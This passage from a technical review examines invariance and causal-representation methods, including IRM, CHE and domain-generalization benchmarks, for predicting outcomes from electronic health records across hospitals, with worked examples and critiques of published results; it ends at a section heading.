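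Comparing hospitals also cannot reveal a practice they all share. American hospitals all follow the same rule for coding suspected diagnoses, so the link between a pneumonia code and death could look stable across fifty of them and still change in a country with a different rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a spurious feature can look invariant when the relevant nuisance factors do not vary between environments.

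IRM is more exposed to this problem than ICP. In the second version of the two-hospital example, where both hospitals code the same way and only the variance of severity differs, ICP returned severity alone because it keeps only what all surviving sets share. IRM picks the most accurate invariant predictor, which here also uses the code and has an error of 0.5, compared with 1 for severity alone. At a hospital that codes every patient three points higher, that predictor's error would be 2.75.

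### Failures of IRM with unlimited data

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed IRM for yes-or-no outcomes, assuming unlimited data from each environment. In their model, some features have the same relation to the outcome everywhere, and d others have a relation that varies. They prove that in the linear case, IRM's best solution is the best invariant predictor only if there are more than d training environments. With d or fewer, it also uses the features whose relation varies.

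IRM can accept a combination of codes as invariant even when neither code is stable on its own. Suppose two codes, P and Q, are scores with independent noise of variance 1. At hospital A, code P averages +2 for patients who will die and −2 for survivors, while code Q averages +1 and −1. At hospital B the two codes swap roles. Their sum averages +3 and −3 at both hospitals, so IRM accepts it as invariant. If true severity averages only +1 and −1, with the same noise, and half the patients die, classifying patients by severity gets 16% wrong, while classifying them by the sum gets only 2% wrong. But the sum would be useless at a hospital where neither code is related to death. Adding a third training hospital where P averages +1 and −1 and Q is uninformative would solve the problem, because no combination of the codes is equally informative at all three.

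This requirement is hard to meet with health records. Even the large billing study covered far fewer hospitals than there are diagnosis codes. Fewer hospitals may be enough, though, because a few habits, such as how thoroughly a hospital codes, could account for much of the variation in thousands of codes.

For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features for almost all training patients but behaves like an ordinary model for patients who look different from them. At a hospital sufficiently unlike the training hospitals, it therefore behaves like an ordinary model for nearly every patient. IRMv1 barely penalizes this predictor. The proof shows that the predictor exists, but not that training would find it. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) note that the construction relies on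 environments that barely overlap, which is doubtful for hospitals with similar patients.

Kamath and colleagues found a simpler failure, which comes from the shortcut in IRMv1. They use two binary features and a binary outcome. The stable feature matches the outcome for 90% of patients everywhere. The unstable one matches it for 80% at the first training hospital and 75% at the second, but for only 10% at a new hospital. (The hospitals are a clinical reading of their abstract environments.) The table gives half the mean squared error of each predictor:

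| Predictor | First training hospital | Second training hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with a very large λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Exact IRM uses only the stable feature. IRMv1 relies on the unstable feature even more than ordinary training does, because its penalty measures only whether rescaling all the predictions would improve them. If predictions are slightly too high for one group of patients and too low for another, the errors can cancel, making the slope measured by the penalty zero. More training hospitals of the same kind would not help, since the slope is zero at all of them. All three predictors' yes-or-no classifications follow the stable feature, so the failure affects only the predicted probabilities.

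In experiments with neural networks on the coloured digits, IRMv1 clearly beat ordinary training in the original set-up. In a set-up based on the table, the two performed about equally well, so IRMv1 did not do as badly as the theory predicts. Kamath and colleagues also note that Arjovsky and colleagues used test results to choose IRMv1's settings, which gave it an advantage.

Exact IRM can also choose a poor predictor, because several may be invariant and the one with the lowest error at the training hospitals may not be the best elsewhere. With a limited number of patients, hospitals also differ slightly by chance, so there may be no exactly invariant predictor. In one example with three environments, changing the match rates by half a percentage point or less made the linear version of IRM predict zero for everyone. A moderate λ tolerates such noise, but Kamath and colleagues knew of no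 principled way to choose it.

### Repairs

Krueger and colleagues proposed penalizing differences in error between environments, but Rosenfeld and colleagues show that their own results also apply to this method and similar ones. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) prove that invariance alone is insufficient for linear classification, even with restrictions on how environments may differ. They add an information bottleneck, which limits how much information the representation carries, and prove that it fixes key failures when the stable features contain everything the record reveals about the outcome. The model can then discard the local codes without losing accuracy. This is a strong condition for health records, where a nurse's extra check may indicate something that no vital sign shows.

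According to *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026), two other methods, Causal Dantzig and NegDRO, can handle hidden confounders, but only if the whole system is linear and environments differ in specific additive ways. A hospital that changes its treatment policy may well violate the second condition.

Some of IRM's poor results may come from how researchers train and test it. In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) compared seven versions on the coloured digits. Training on small batches of images instead of all 50,000 at once raised the average accuracy from 67.0% to 68.4% and removed most of the difference between the versions. They also found that testing in only one new environment can make a model falsely appear invariant, even if that environment is very different from the training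 ones, so they recommend testing in several.

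## Can a network be trained to hold causal and spurious features apart?

Instead of comparing hospitals, some researchers use one pooled dataset and change how a neural network learns from it, hoping that the network will keep stable and unstable information apart. The most direct attempt for diagnosis and procedure codes is Causal Healthcare Embedding (CHE), which Luo, Liu and Liu introduced in *Deep Stable Representation Learning on Electronic Health Records* (2022). They argue that invariant causal prediction and similar methods cannot handle shifts that are absent from the training data. CHE does not require records to be labeled by hospital or insurer.

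### Diabetes, insulin and the next diagnosis

CHE predicts the diagnosis codes of a patient's next hospital visit from the diagnosis and procedure codes of earlier visits. Its causal diagram has three nodes: past diagnoses, past procedures and future diagnoses. Past diagnoses have an arrow to past procedures because doctors choose treatments for the diseases they know about. Both have an arrow to future diagnoses because diseases lead to complications and treatments change the course of a disease.

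Luo and colleagues illustrate the problem with diabetes and insulin. Diabetes can damage the retina even in patients who take insulin. Since diabetes and insulin usually appear together in the records, a network can predict retinal disease about equally well from either. If it relies on insulin, it will underestimate the risk for diabetic patients whose insurer does not cover insulin and whose doctors prescribe a diet or another drug instead. Insulin is only a stand-in for procedures in this example, because the experiments used no prescription data.

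They propose removing the arrow from diagnoses to procedures. A randomized trial does this by design. An analyst can imitate a trial with existing records by giving some patients more weight than others.

### What weights can and cannot remove

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 400 have diabetes and 400 receive insulin. Hospitals also give insulin to some patients without diabetes whose blood sugar rises during an illness. The analyst weights each combination of diabetes and insulin status by the share of patients it would have if the two were independent, divided by its actual share.

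| | Patients | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes and insulin | 360 | 0.44 | 160 |
| Diabetes, no insulin | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Insulin, no diabetes | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Neither | 560 | 0.64 | 360 |

Before weighting, 90% of the patients with diabetes received insulin, compared with 7% of the others. After weighting, the figure was 40% in both groups, so insulin no longer carried any information about diabetes.

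*A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies linear regression on patients weighted so that all features are independent. It proves that every feature outside the "minimal stable variable set" then gets a coefficient of zero, even when the true relationship is not linear. This set is the smallest set of features that predicts the average outcome as well as all the features together. The proof assumes unlimited data, perfect weights and at least some patients with every combination of features.

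Weighting helps the regression because the regression can fit only straight lines. Suppose the risk of retinal disease rises sharply above a certain blood sugar level, and doctors prescribe insulin at about that level. A straight line in blood sugar cannot reproduce the jump, so an unweighted regression uses insulin to account for it. A flexible network with unlimited data would learn the jump from blood sugar, and weights based on the features would not change its predictions. Weighting can therefore help neural networks only because data and training are limited.

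Weighting also reduces the effective sample size. In the example, 80 patients account for almost half of the total weight, and the weighted sample is about as informative as 314 equally weighted patients. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* that making every feature independent of every other inflates the variance of the estimates, especially when the features are strongly correlated. To reduce this variance, they average several sets of weights learned from different random starting points. Any such method is hard to apply to thousands of diagnosis codes, many of which describe the same diseases.

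A more basic problem is that the minimal stable variable set may include features that don't cause the outcome. Xu and colleagues show that the set consists of causes when the outcome is a function of the features in it plus noise independent of all the features. An unrecorded confounder breaks this condition. Suppose half of a hospital's diabetic patients have a severe form that the codes don't record, and doctors give insulin to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Complications follow in 40% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones, whether or not the patient takes insulin. Insulin then has no effect on complications, but 34% of the diabetic patients on it develop them, compared with 16% of those not on it.

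Weighting patients by their recorded features cannot change those two percentages, because all diabetic patients on insulin have the same recorded features and therefore get the same weight. Even after perfect decorrelation, insulin still appears to double the risk. Insulin also belongs to the minimal stable variable set because it improves the prediction.

Luo and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming "ignorability", by which they mean that any other confounder is unrelated to both diagnoses and procedures. They leave such confounders out of the diagram. Confounding by indication alone makes this assumption implausible for health records.

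### A dependence measure applied to one patient at a time

There are too many combinations of codes for CHE to compute its weights from a table like the one above, so it first compresses a patient's past diagnoses into a representation of 16, 32 or 64 numbers and the past procedures into another of the same length. It then measures the dependence between the two with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which can detect non-linear as well as linear relationships.

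The standard calculation for n patients works as follows:

1. For every pair of patients, compute how similar their diagnosis representations are, using exp(−distance²/σ²). The result is 1 for identical representations and close to 0 for very different ones. The constant σ sets the scale.
2. Do the same for their procedure representations. This gives two n-by-n tables, K and L.
3. Centre both tables, so that every row and column averages zero. Multiply the matching entries, add up the products and divide by (n − 1)².

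In matrix notation this is HSIC = Tr(KJLJ)/(n − 1)², where J centres the matrices and Tr sums the diagonal. HSIC is high if patients with similar diagnoses also tend to have similar procedures. With unlimited patients and a suitable similarity function, it is zero exactly when diagnoses and procedures are independent.

CHE uses the same formula but replaces the n patients with the r numbers in one patient's representation. K then contains the similarity between each pair of numbers in the diagnosis representation, and L contains the same for the procedure representation. CHE computes a value for each visit and averages these values over all visits.

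The value for a visit shows whether positions that hold similar numbers in one representation also hold similar numbers in the other, but the order of positions in a neural network is arbitrary. The value does not measure dependence between diagnoses and procedures, because that requires data from many patients, and one visit supplies only one diagnosis history and one procedure history.

For example, suppose the diagnosis representation is (1, 1, 0, 0) for patients with diabetes and (0, 0, 1, 1) for the others. The procedure representation is (1, 0, 1, 0) for patients on insulin and (0, 1, 0, 1) for the others. Half of the patients have diabetes, half receive insulin, and σ is 1. Swapping the second and third positions of the procedure representation, and reconnecting the next layer to match, does not change the network's predictions.

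| Who receives insulin | CHE's measure | CHE's measure after the swap | HSIC across patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the patients with diabetes | 0 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Patients chosen at random | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

The standard HSIC gives different values for the two hospitals, and the swap does not affect it. CHE's measure gives the same value for complete dependence as for none, and renumbering the network's units changes it. Luo and colleagues cite a theorem that links an HSIC of zero to independence, but the theorem concerns variables that differ from patient to patient, so it does not apply to this calculation.

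Other decorrelation methods compare many samples. *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2021), an image recognition paper that Luo and colleagues cite, stores features from earlier batches of images so that the weights reflect more of the dataset. Removing the stored features and learning the weights within each batch made the results noticeably less consistent. CHE goes much further than removing stored features, because it compares no patients at all.

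### Weights that can shrink to zero

Each visit in CHE has its own weight, which starts at 1. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the weights fixed, and update the network to reduce its weighted prediction error.
2. Keep the network fixed, and update the weights to reduce the HSIC. A coefficient ε sets the strength of this step.

Training stops when results on a validation set have not improved for 20 rounds.

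In the second step, the weight multiplies both representations of the visit. A weight of zero sets every number in them to zero, so all positions become equally similar and the HSIC is zero whatever the patient's codes were. Xu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues require the weights to average 1, which rules out setting them all to zero. The published equations and training algorithm of CHE contain no such constraint. They also give each visit its own term in the sum, so one patient's weight cannot offset another's, unlike in the table of 1,000 patients. Each weight can therefore minimize its own term by going to zero.

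Small weights alone can greatly reduce the HSIC. When the numbers in a representation are close together relative to σ, the HSIC falls with the fourth power of the weight. In the four-number example after the swap, giving everyone a weight of 0.1 would reduce it about 4,000-fold, and a weight of 0.14 would reduce it about 1,000-fold. Luo and colleagues report that their optimization reduced the HSIC more than 1,000-fold and conclude that non-causal features no longer interfere. But shrinking the weights could produce the same reduction without removing any dependence.

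One of their results is harder to explain this way. They plotted one model's HSIC on unweighted test patients, and it was much lower with CHE than without. The network's representations must therefore have changed. But the plot still uses the position-by-position measure, which cannot establish independence across patients. That measure would also fall if the representations' values became less spread out, since halving the spread has the same effect as halving the weights.

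Shrinking weights could cause such a change indirectly. If all the weights fall together, the prediction error that drives the network's updates also shrinks, which under plain gradient descent has the same effect as taking smaller steps. Gradually reducing the step size is a standard way to improve a network. The researchers tried only three fixed learning rates. The model with CHE trained for more steps before stopping, as expected with smaller steps.

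The effect of ε also fits the explanation that the method works by shrinking the weights. The smallest values, 0.1 and 0.3, gave the best predictions for all models on both datasets. At 3 or 10, the main accuracy measures fell by more than 30% on the smaller dataset. Shrinking weights could explain this drop, because a large ε would soon leave the network with almost nothing to learn from. If the method instead worked by removing a harmful dependence, one might expect somewhat stronger removal to help. But heavy weighting can also ruin a valid method by wasting data, so this evidence does not settle the question. Two simple tests would be to fix the average weight at 1 and to compare CHE with an ordinary network whose learning rate declines.

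### Results across insurers

Luo and colleagues tested CHE on two databases from the same Boston hospital, MIMIC-IV and its predecessor MIMIC-III, which covers intensive care patients from 2001 to 2012. They kept only patients with at least three admissions, which left 10,023 in MIMIC-IV and 1,970 in MIMIC-III. They added CHE to five existing networks, most of them designed for health records.

One experiment divided patients at random into training, validation and test groups. The other trained the models on patients with Medicare and tested them on privately insured patients in MIMIC-III and on patients with "other" insurance in MIMIC-IV. The scores measured how many of the next visit's codes were among the model's top 10 or 20 predictions, and one of them, NDCG, also gave more credit for correct codes near the top. Averaged over all scores and networks, CHE gave a relative improvement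 of 4.1% on the random splits and 10.1% across insurers.

The table shows NDCG for the top 10 codes, without and with CHE.

| Network | MIMIC-III, random | MIMIC-III, new insurer | MIMIC-IV, random | MIMIC-IV, new insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.265 → 0.276 | 0.208 → 0.218 | 0.347 → 0.359 | 0.440 → 0.465 |
| RETAIN | 0.341 → 0.355 | 0.239 → 0.250 | 0.410 → 0.423 | 0.520 → 0.563 |
| Dipole | 0.307 → 0.337 | 0.229 → 0.273 | 0.380 → 0.405 | 0.474 → 0.518 |
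| ConCare | 0.296 → 0.307 | 0.214 → 0.225 | 0.375 → 0.388 | 0.491 → 0.527 |
| StageNet | 0.336 → 0.343 | 0.215 → 0.230 | 0.398 → 0.406 | 0.572 → 0.686 |

CHE improved every score, and the researchers report that the improvements were statistically significant over five random starts, so a hospital that wants better predictions might reasonably try the method. Whether the improvement comes from ignoring spurious correlations is a separate question.

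In MIMIC-IV, all five networks scored higher on patients with a new type of insurance than on the random split, even without CHE, though the new insurance was supposed to make the test harder. The LSTM, for example, scored 0.44 on these patients and 0.35 on the random split. Their records may have been more repetitive and so easier to predict, since the next visit's codes include chronic diseases that the patient already had. StageNet's rise from 0.57 to 0.69, the largest gain in the study, comes from this test, so it is weak evidence of resistance to harmful shifts.

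The MIMIC-III test is more informative because accuracy did fall there. Without CHE, the average NDCG of the five networks was 0.088 lower for the new insurer than on the random split, and with CHE it was 0.084 lower. CHE raised both scores but left the gap almost unchanged, and the gap should have narrowed if CHE had removed the correlations responsible for the fall. The relative gain was larger across insurers partly because the same absolute improvement is a bigger percentage of a lower score.

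The gain on the random splits also suggests that CHE mainly reduces overfitting, the tendency of a network to memorize accidents of its training data. In a random split, the link between diagnoses and procedures is the same in training and testing, so removing it should bring little benefit and might even reduce accuracy. Overfitting was easy on the MIMIC-III data, with 4,308 different codes for fewer than 2,000 patients. CHE also adds a setting, ε, with five candidate values, so the researchers could try up to five times as many configurations of each network with CHE as without it.

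Luo and colleagues also compared CHE with permutation weighting, which estimates how likely each combination of codes was to arise. Permutation weighting barely improved on the unweighted networks. Luo and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that its estimates are inaccurate because there are so many possible code sequences. But the comparison does not show that CHE's own weights have a causal meaning.

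### The only patient examined

The direct evidence that CHE makes a network rely on causes comes from a single patient in MIMIC-III. The task was to predict background diabetic retinopathy, an early form of retinal damage, from three earlier visits. Luo and colleagues calculated how strongly the prediction depended on the codes of each visit. The contribution of the second visit's diagnoses, which included several diabetes codes, rose from 0.14 in the plain Dipole network to 1.71 with CHE. The contribution of the third visit's procedures fell from 1.25 to 0.36. Luo and colleagues conclude that the network relies more on causal features with CHE.

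But the second visit's list also contains 362.01, the ICD-9 code for background diabetic retinopathy. (The paper gives the code to be predicted as 36021, apparently with two digits transposed.) The patient already had the diagnosis, and the network may only have learned that codes for chronic diseases recur. Learning this helps predict the next visit's codes, but it does not show that the network has identified diabetes as the cause.

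A more convincing check would use many patients and only new diagnoses. Researchers could also change the procedure codes in a record while keeping the diagnoses fixed, to see whether CHE makes predictions depend less on procedures. Less dependence would not necessarily be an improvement, though, because the paper's own diagram has an arrow from procedures to future diagnoses.

### Splitting the representation in two

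Other researchers have the network learn two representations of each patient, one for causal features and one for the rest. The training objective then needs a rule that decides which features go in which representation. If it treats the two alike, a network that stores physiology in the first and billing habits in the second scores exactly as well as one that does the reverse. Requiring the representations to be independent does not help, because swapping their contents leaves them just as independent.

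In *Robust Multimodal Representation Learning in Healthcare*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2026) try to separate causal from spurious features by how easily a network learns them. For each type of data, such as codes, measurements or notes, a learned gate sends a share τ of the information to a "causal" stream and the remaining 1 − τ to a "biased" one. Each stream produces half of the representation and has its own classifier.

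The causal classifier uses the ordinary loss. The biased one uses generalized cross-entropy, (1 − pᵍ)/g, where p is the probability the classifier gives the patient's true outcome and g is a setting between 0 and 1. This multiplies each patient's influence on training by pᵍ, relative to the ordinary loss. With g = 0.7, a patient with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of the usual influence, while a patient with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%. The biased classifier therefore concentrates on patterns that are easy to learn. Another term in the objective reduces the mutual information between the halves, a measure of dependence that is zero only if they are independent.

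The idea makes sense for images like the coloured digits, where colour is spurious and much easier to learn than shape. But in health records, the easy patterns often reflect disease. Old age and very low blood pressure are simple, strong predictors of death, and they would both count as biased under this rule. A local coding habit spread over hundreds of codes might be hard to learn and so end up in the causal half.

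The separation is also incomplete by design. Both classifiers receive both halves of the representation, including when the causal classifier makes the final prediction. Nothing in that step prevents it from using the half labelled as biased.

Adding the method to an existing network called MUSE raised the AUROC for predicting death from 0.900 to 0.922 in MIMIC-IV, and from 0.902 to 0.933 in eICU, a database from 208 American hospitals. In MIMIC-IV, removing the generalized cross-entropy lowered the AUROC by 0.014, and removing the mutual-information term lowered it by 0.017, so both parts contribute to accuracy. The results do not show that either part removes spurious correlations, because Zhu and colleagues report no test on deliberately shifted data, although they could have run one using the eICU hospitals.

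They offer a visual check instead, a two-dimensional plot of the representations for readmission. Patients with different outcomes are more separated in the causal half and mixed together in the biased half. They take this as confirmation that the biased half captures spurious correlations, but the plot suggests the opposite. Spurious features are a problem because they predict the outcome in the training data, so a half full of them should separate the patients too. Mixed outcomes suggest that the biased half contains little predictive information of any kind, and any spurious predictors are probably in the causal half.

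The training objective in *Multi-task Heterogeneous Graph Learning on Electronic Health Records* (Chan, Yin and colleagues, 2024) has the same difficulty. The network connects patients and visits with codes for diagnoses, prescriptions and procedures, then separates "causal" from "trivial" features. The causal part learns to predict the outcome, while an additional term pushes the trivial part towards random noise, so whatever predicts the outcome in the training data counts as causal.

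This fails in Chan and colleagues' own example. Doctors who suspect interstitial lung disease order a special imaging protocol to confirm it, so the protocol predicts the diagnosis without causing it. Chan and colleagues call the protocol a shortcut, but training would place it in the causal part because it is predictive. Together, the denoising module and a module that shares information between tasks raised the AUROC for readmission in MIMIC-III from 0.617 to 0.713, and each helped on its own. These figures come from cross-validation within one hospital's records, where shortcuts help prediction. The researchers also acknowledge that the attention weights they use to interpret the model do not necessarily give a causal explanation.

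### Keeping missing data as a signal

In *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness*, Liang, Pan and Xiong (2025) do not try to remove the care process. They studied 20,000 patients who left the Boston hospital alive. All had structured data such as codes, but 35% had no usable discharge summary, and only 7% had a usable chest X-ray. Among the 1,293 patients with all four types of data, including radiology reports, 20.7% returned to the hospital within 30 days, compared with 13.3% of the others.

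The network takes the list of available data types as an input and uses it to weight each type. During training, it also hides one type at random and learns to reconstruct that type's representation from the others. Finally, for each pattern of available data, a correction called the rectifier measures the average prediction error on held-out patients. If the error exceeds a threshold, the rectifier adjusts the prediction for every patient with that pattern. For example, it adds 3 percentage points if the held-out predictions were 3 points too low on average.

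The network outperformed all 13 methods in the comparison. Its AUROC was 0.773 for readmission, compared with 0.741 for the best competitor, and 0.868 for a later intensive care stay, compared with 0.845. A simple combination of the data had an AUROC of 0.706 for readmission. Using availability patterns added 0.029, reconstruction added 0.023 and the rectifier added 0.015. The gain from availability patterns extends the Leuven result on missingness indicators from single measurements to whole types of data, and it is larger.

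"Causal" in the title means something different from what it means in CHE. Liang and colleagues model the pattern of available data as a treatment, which stands for the decision to collect the data and the care that goes with it. They call the rectifier's correction the part of the treatment's effect that the rest of the network missed. But in their diagram, the patient's unobserved health influences both the pattern and the outcome, since doctors order more tests for sicker patients. The average error for a pattern therefore combines any effect of the extra care with the effect of the patient's health, and the correction doesn't separate the two.

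The researchers note that data availability also depends on how well the linked databases cover each patient, so some gaps do not reflect a doctor's decision. This dependence on coverage resembles the source artefact in the UK Biobank model. They have not yet assessed missingness from non-clinical causes.

This approach avoids the labelling problem because it has no causal half. Like the nurses' extra checks, the availability patterns can help a hospital rank its own patients but may mislead at other hospitals.

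### Removing the caregiver's style from notes

The rule can also come from people who know how the records were produced. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) observe in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* that hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers. Caregivers write in different styles, so a network can learn to recognize a condition from the style of the note. The association disappears at another hospital, where other people write the notes.

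Ideally, the network would train on notes by every caregiver about every patient, so that writing style carried no information about a patient's condition. Feder and colleagues estimate the missing notes in two ways. The first uses a language model to rewrite a note in the style of notes that another caregiver wrote about similar patients. The second, which produced their main clinical results, changes the note's numerical representation rather than its text.

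That calculation uses a method from economics called difference-in-differences. Suppose Dr A wrote both a patient's progress note and discharge summary, and the researchers want to know what the summary would have looked like if Dr B had written it. They find a patient with similar drugs, test results and vital signs whose progress note also came from Dr A, but whose summary came from Dr B. They take the change from the matched patient's progress note to the summary and add it to the first patient's progress note. If one number in the representation rose from 3 to 7 for the matched patient and was 2 in the first patient's progress note, the estimate for Dr B's summary is 6.

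The researchers trained on MIMIC-III and tested on notes from outside that database. The main task was finding the medical conditions mentioned in a note. On the outside notes, the method improved precision by more than 7 percentage points over ordinary training, and recall (the share of true conditions it found) by more than 8. It also did better than reweighting, IRM and two other methods designed for shifted data. A second task, dividing notes into sections without using headings, gave a similar result on private data from elsewhere.

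The method brought no improvement on notes from MIMIC-III. This is what we would expect if it removed a correlation that holds in the training hospital but fails elsewhere. CHE, by contrast, helped in both settings. Generating more notes with a language model, without matching patients, worked best of all the methods on MIMIC-III notes, but on outside notes it did worse than every method designed to handle shifts. The evidence that the network ignores a correlation specific to the training hospital is therefore much stronger here than for the other methods, although the tasks concern what a note contains, not what will happen to the patient.

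The researchers, not the network, decided in advance that style was spurious, and they supplied each caregiver's identity. They also had to assume that the matching data capture everything that affects both who writes a note and what it contains. Their example is a caregiver who mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it. A naive model would treat the blood pressure reading as part of that caregiver's style and add false readings to other patients' notes. Matching on vital signs prevents this error, but if a caregiver's patients are sicker in ways the record does not show, the model will still treat part of their illness as style. For the difference-in-differences step, the researchers also assumed that a change of caregiver has the same effect on the notes of all matched patients.

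Such errors may be tolerable. In simulations, Feder and colleagues deliberately corrupted the estimated examples, and reweighting did better only when the corruption was strong. Reweighting does poorly when the spurious attribute and the outcome are closely linked, because few patients then break the pattern (80 in the insulin example).

A similar method for diagnosis codes would estimate which codes each insurer's coders would have assigned to the same patient. Researchers would have to match patients across insurers on information that coding does not affect, such as laboratory values. They would also have to name each source of distortion beforehand. Removing the insurer's influence would still leave the influence of the ward, the referral pattern and the decision to test.

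## Do invariance methods beat ordinary training at new hospitals?

Invariance methods are meant to stay accurate at hospitals that supplied no training data. To test this, researchers train one model with an invariance method and another by ordinary training, both on pooled records from several hospitals, then compare them at a hospital left out of training. Careful researchers also train an "oracle" model on that hospital's own patients. If the ordinary model matches the oracle, an invariance method has little room to improve on it.

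A developer must also choose settings, such as the strength of IRM's penalty, without using data from the held-back hospital. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method without a rule for making this choice is incomplete. In its tests on seven image datasets, carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as any of the specialized methods.

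### A regional split with nothing to gain

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, ran the same kind of test on eICU, the American multi-hospital database. They trained neural networks on hospitals in the Midwest, West and Northeast and tested them on hospitals in the South. The models predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data, and the dataset covered 30,680 patients. For each method, they tried ten random settings, kept the one with the best AUROC on other patients from the training regions, and repeated the procedure five times.

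Ordinary training reached an AUROC of 0.879 in the South. IRM reached 0.870, and the six other methods scored between 0.856 and 0.876. Oracles trained on southern data did no better than ordinary training, scoring 0.852 when trained only on southern patients and 0.878 when trained on all regions. The South was therefore hardly a new environment, and Zhang and colleagues say it would be unfair to judge the methods on this split. Each region pools dozens of hospitals, so differences in local practices may have largely averaged out. Strengthening the invariance penalties still lowered accuracy in the South.

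In the chest X-ray data, there was a real gap between ordinary training on American images, which scored 0.718 for pneumonia at a hospital outside the United States, and the oracle, which scored 0.841. The best method, CORAL, scored 0.756, but its gain of 0.038 over ordinary training was smaller than the variation in ordinary training between repetitions, which was about 0.05. When the task was to detect eight conditions at once, CORAL did slightly worse than ordinary training (0.855 against 0.862).

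### Planting a false signal

The researchers then added a spurious correlation to the eICU data by giving each patient a new column that copied the outcome with some errors. The column was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions, but for 90% in the South. The column works like a local code that nearly always accompanies death in the training hospitals and usually accompanies survival elsewhere.

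They chose the settings in two ways. One used patients from the training regions, as before. The other used a separate group of hospitals with no recorded region, where the column was wrong half the time and therefore useless.

| AUROC in the South | Settings chosen on training regions | Settings chosen on the separate group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.305 | 0.678 |
| IRM | 0.347 | 0.733 |
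| Best invariance method | 0.400 | 0.733 |
| Ordinary training without the column | 0.879 | 0.871 |

Invariance methods helped, but every model ranked patients worse than chance when its settings were chosen on the training regions. Choosing the settings on the separate group improved ordinary training by 0.37, far more than any change of method did. A developer who knew the column was unreliable could have beaten all the models by deleting it.

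The advantage of invariance methods shrank when the planted signal was weaker. With error rates of 20% to 40% in the training regions, ordinary training scored 0.694 and the best invariance method scored 0.726. With rates of 40% to 60%, the planted column carried almost no information and all the methods scored about the same.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues planted a signal in the patients' recorded weight. When the strength of this signal varied more between training regions, the AUROC of ordinary training rose from 0.388 to 0.556, and that of the best method rose from 0.440 to 0.655. This fits the theory that invariance methods need environments that differ in the unstable correlation, although ordinary training improved too.

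A third experiment selectively removed patients from the data so that men had a much higher death rate than women in the training regions and a much lower one in the South. When the models used sex as an input and their settings were chosen on the training regions, ordinary training scored 0.652 and no invariance method scored above 0.657. Leaving sex out raised the score of ordinary training to 0.766.

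### Four intensive care databases

The clearest evidence that models perform worse at new hospitals comes from Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*. They harmonized 311,400 intensive care stays from one Dutch and one Swiss database, eICU and MIMIC-IV. They trained neural networks to predict death in intensive care from the first 24 hours of data, and to predict the onset of kidney injury or sepsis within the next six hours.

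Moving a model to another database lowered its AUROC by as much as 0.21, the drop for a kidney injury model trained on the Dutch data and tested on eICU. A model can also score as well on a new database as on its original one and still do worse than a model trained there. A sepsis model trained on eICU scored 0.749 on eICU and 0.769 on MIMIC-IV, but a model trained on MIMIC-IV itself scored 0.824.

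Models trained in the ordinary way on three databases usually did about as well on the fourth as the best model trained on just one. This is useful because a developer would not know in advance which single database was best. But the pooled models often overestimated risk, so a new hospital would still have to recalibrate them.

The researchers then tried five methods that aim for stable predictions, using Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's test software. The table gives the average AUROC over the four held-out databases.

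| Method | What it adds to ordinary training | Death | Kidney injury | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | nothing | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| GroupDRO | more weight on the training database with the largest error | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| CORAL | a penalty if representations have different averages or correlations | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| MLDG | training steps that must also help on other databases | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
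| VREx | a penalty if errors differ between databases | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Fishr | a penalty if the variance of training gradients differs | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

VREx produced the largest single gain, raising the AUROC for kidney injury in the Swiss data from 0.683 to 0.754, but on the same task it lowered the AUROC for eICU from 0.804 to 0.656. GroupDRO was significantly better than ordinary training in 2 of 12 comparisons and never significantly worse. However, the researchers counted any p-value below 0.1 as significant, and chance alone would produce about one such difference in 12 comparisons.

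VREx and Fishr did poorly partly because their settings are hard to choose. With a penalty of zero, both methods become ordinary training, so a good selection rule should have prevented most of these losses. But invariance itself can also do harm. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) found that invariance made representations worse in unseen environments on Camelyon-17, a set of tumour images from several hospitals.

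The study did not test IRM. Rockenschaub and colleagues also note that three training databases may be too few for a method to detect which relationships are invariant. This is a serious limitation, given Rosenfeld and colleagues' proof that IRM can need more environments than there are unstable features. But adding hospitals also improves ordinary training. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that eICU has so many hospitals that nearly every test hospital resembles one in the training data, which would explain why Zhang and colleagues found no gap. Invariance methods may therefore outperform ordinary training only for some intermediate number of hospitals, if at all.

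### Small gains across nine databases

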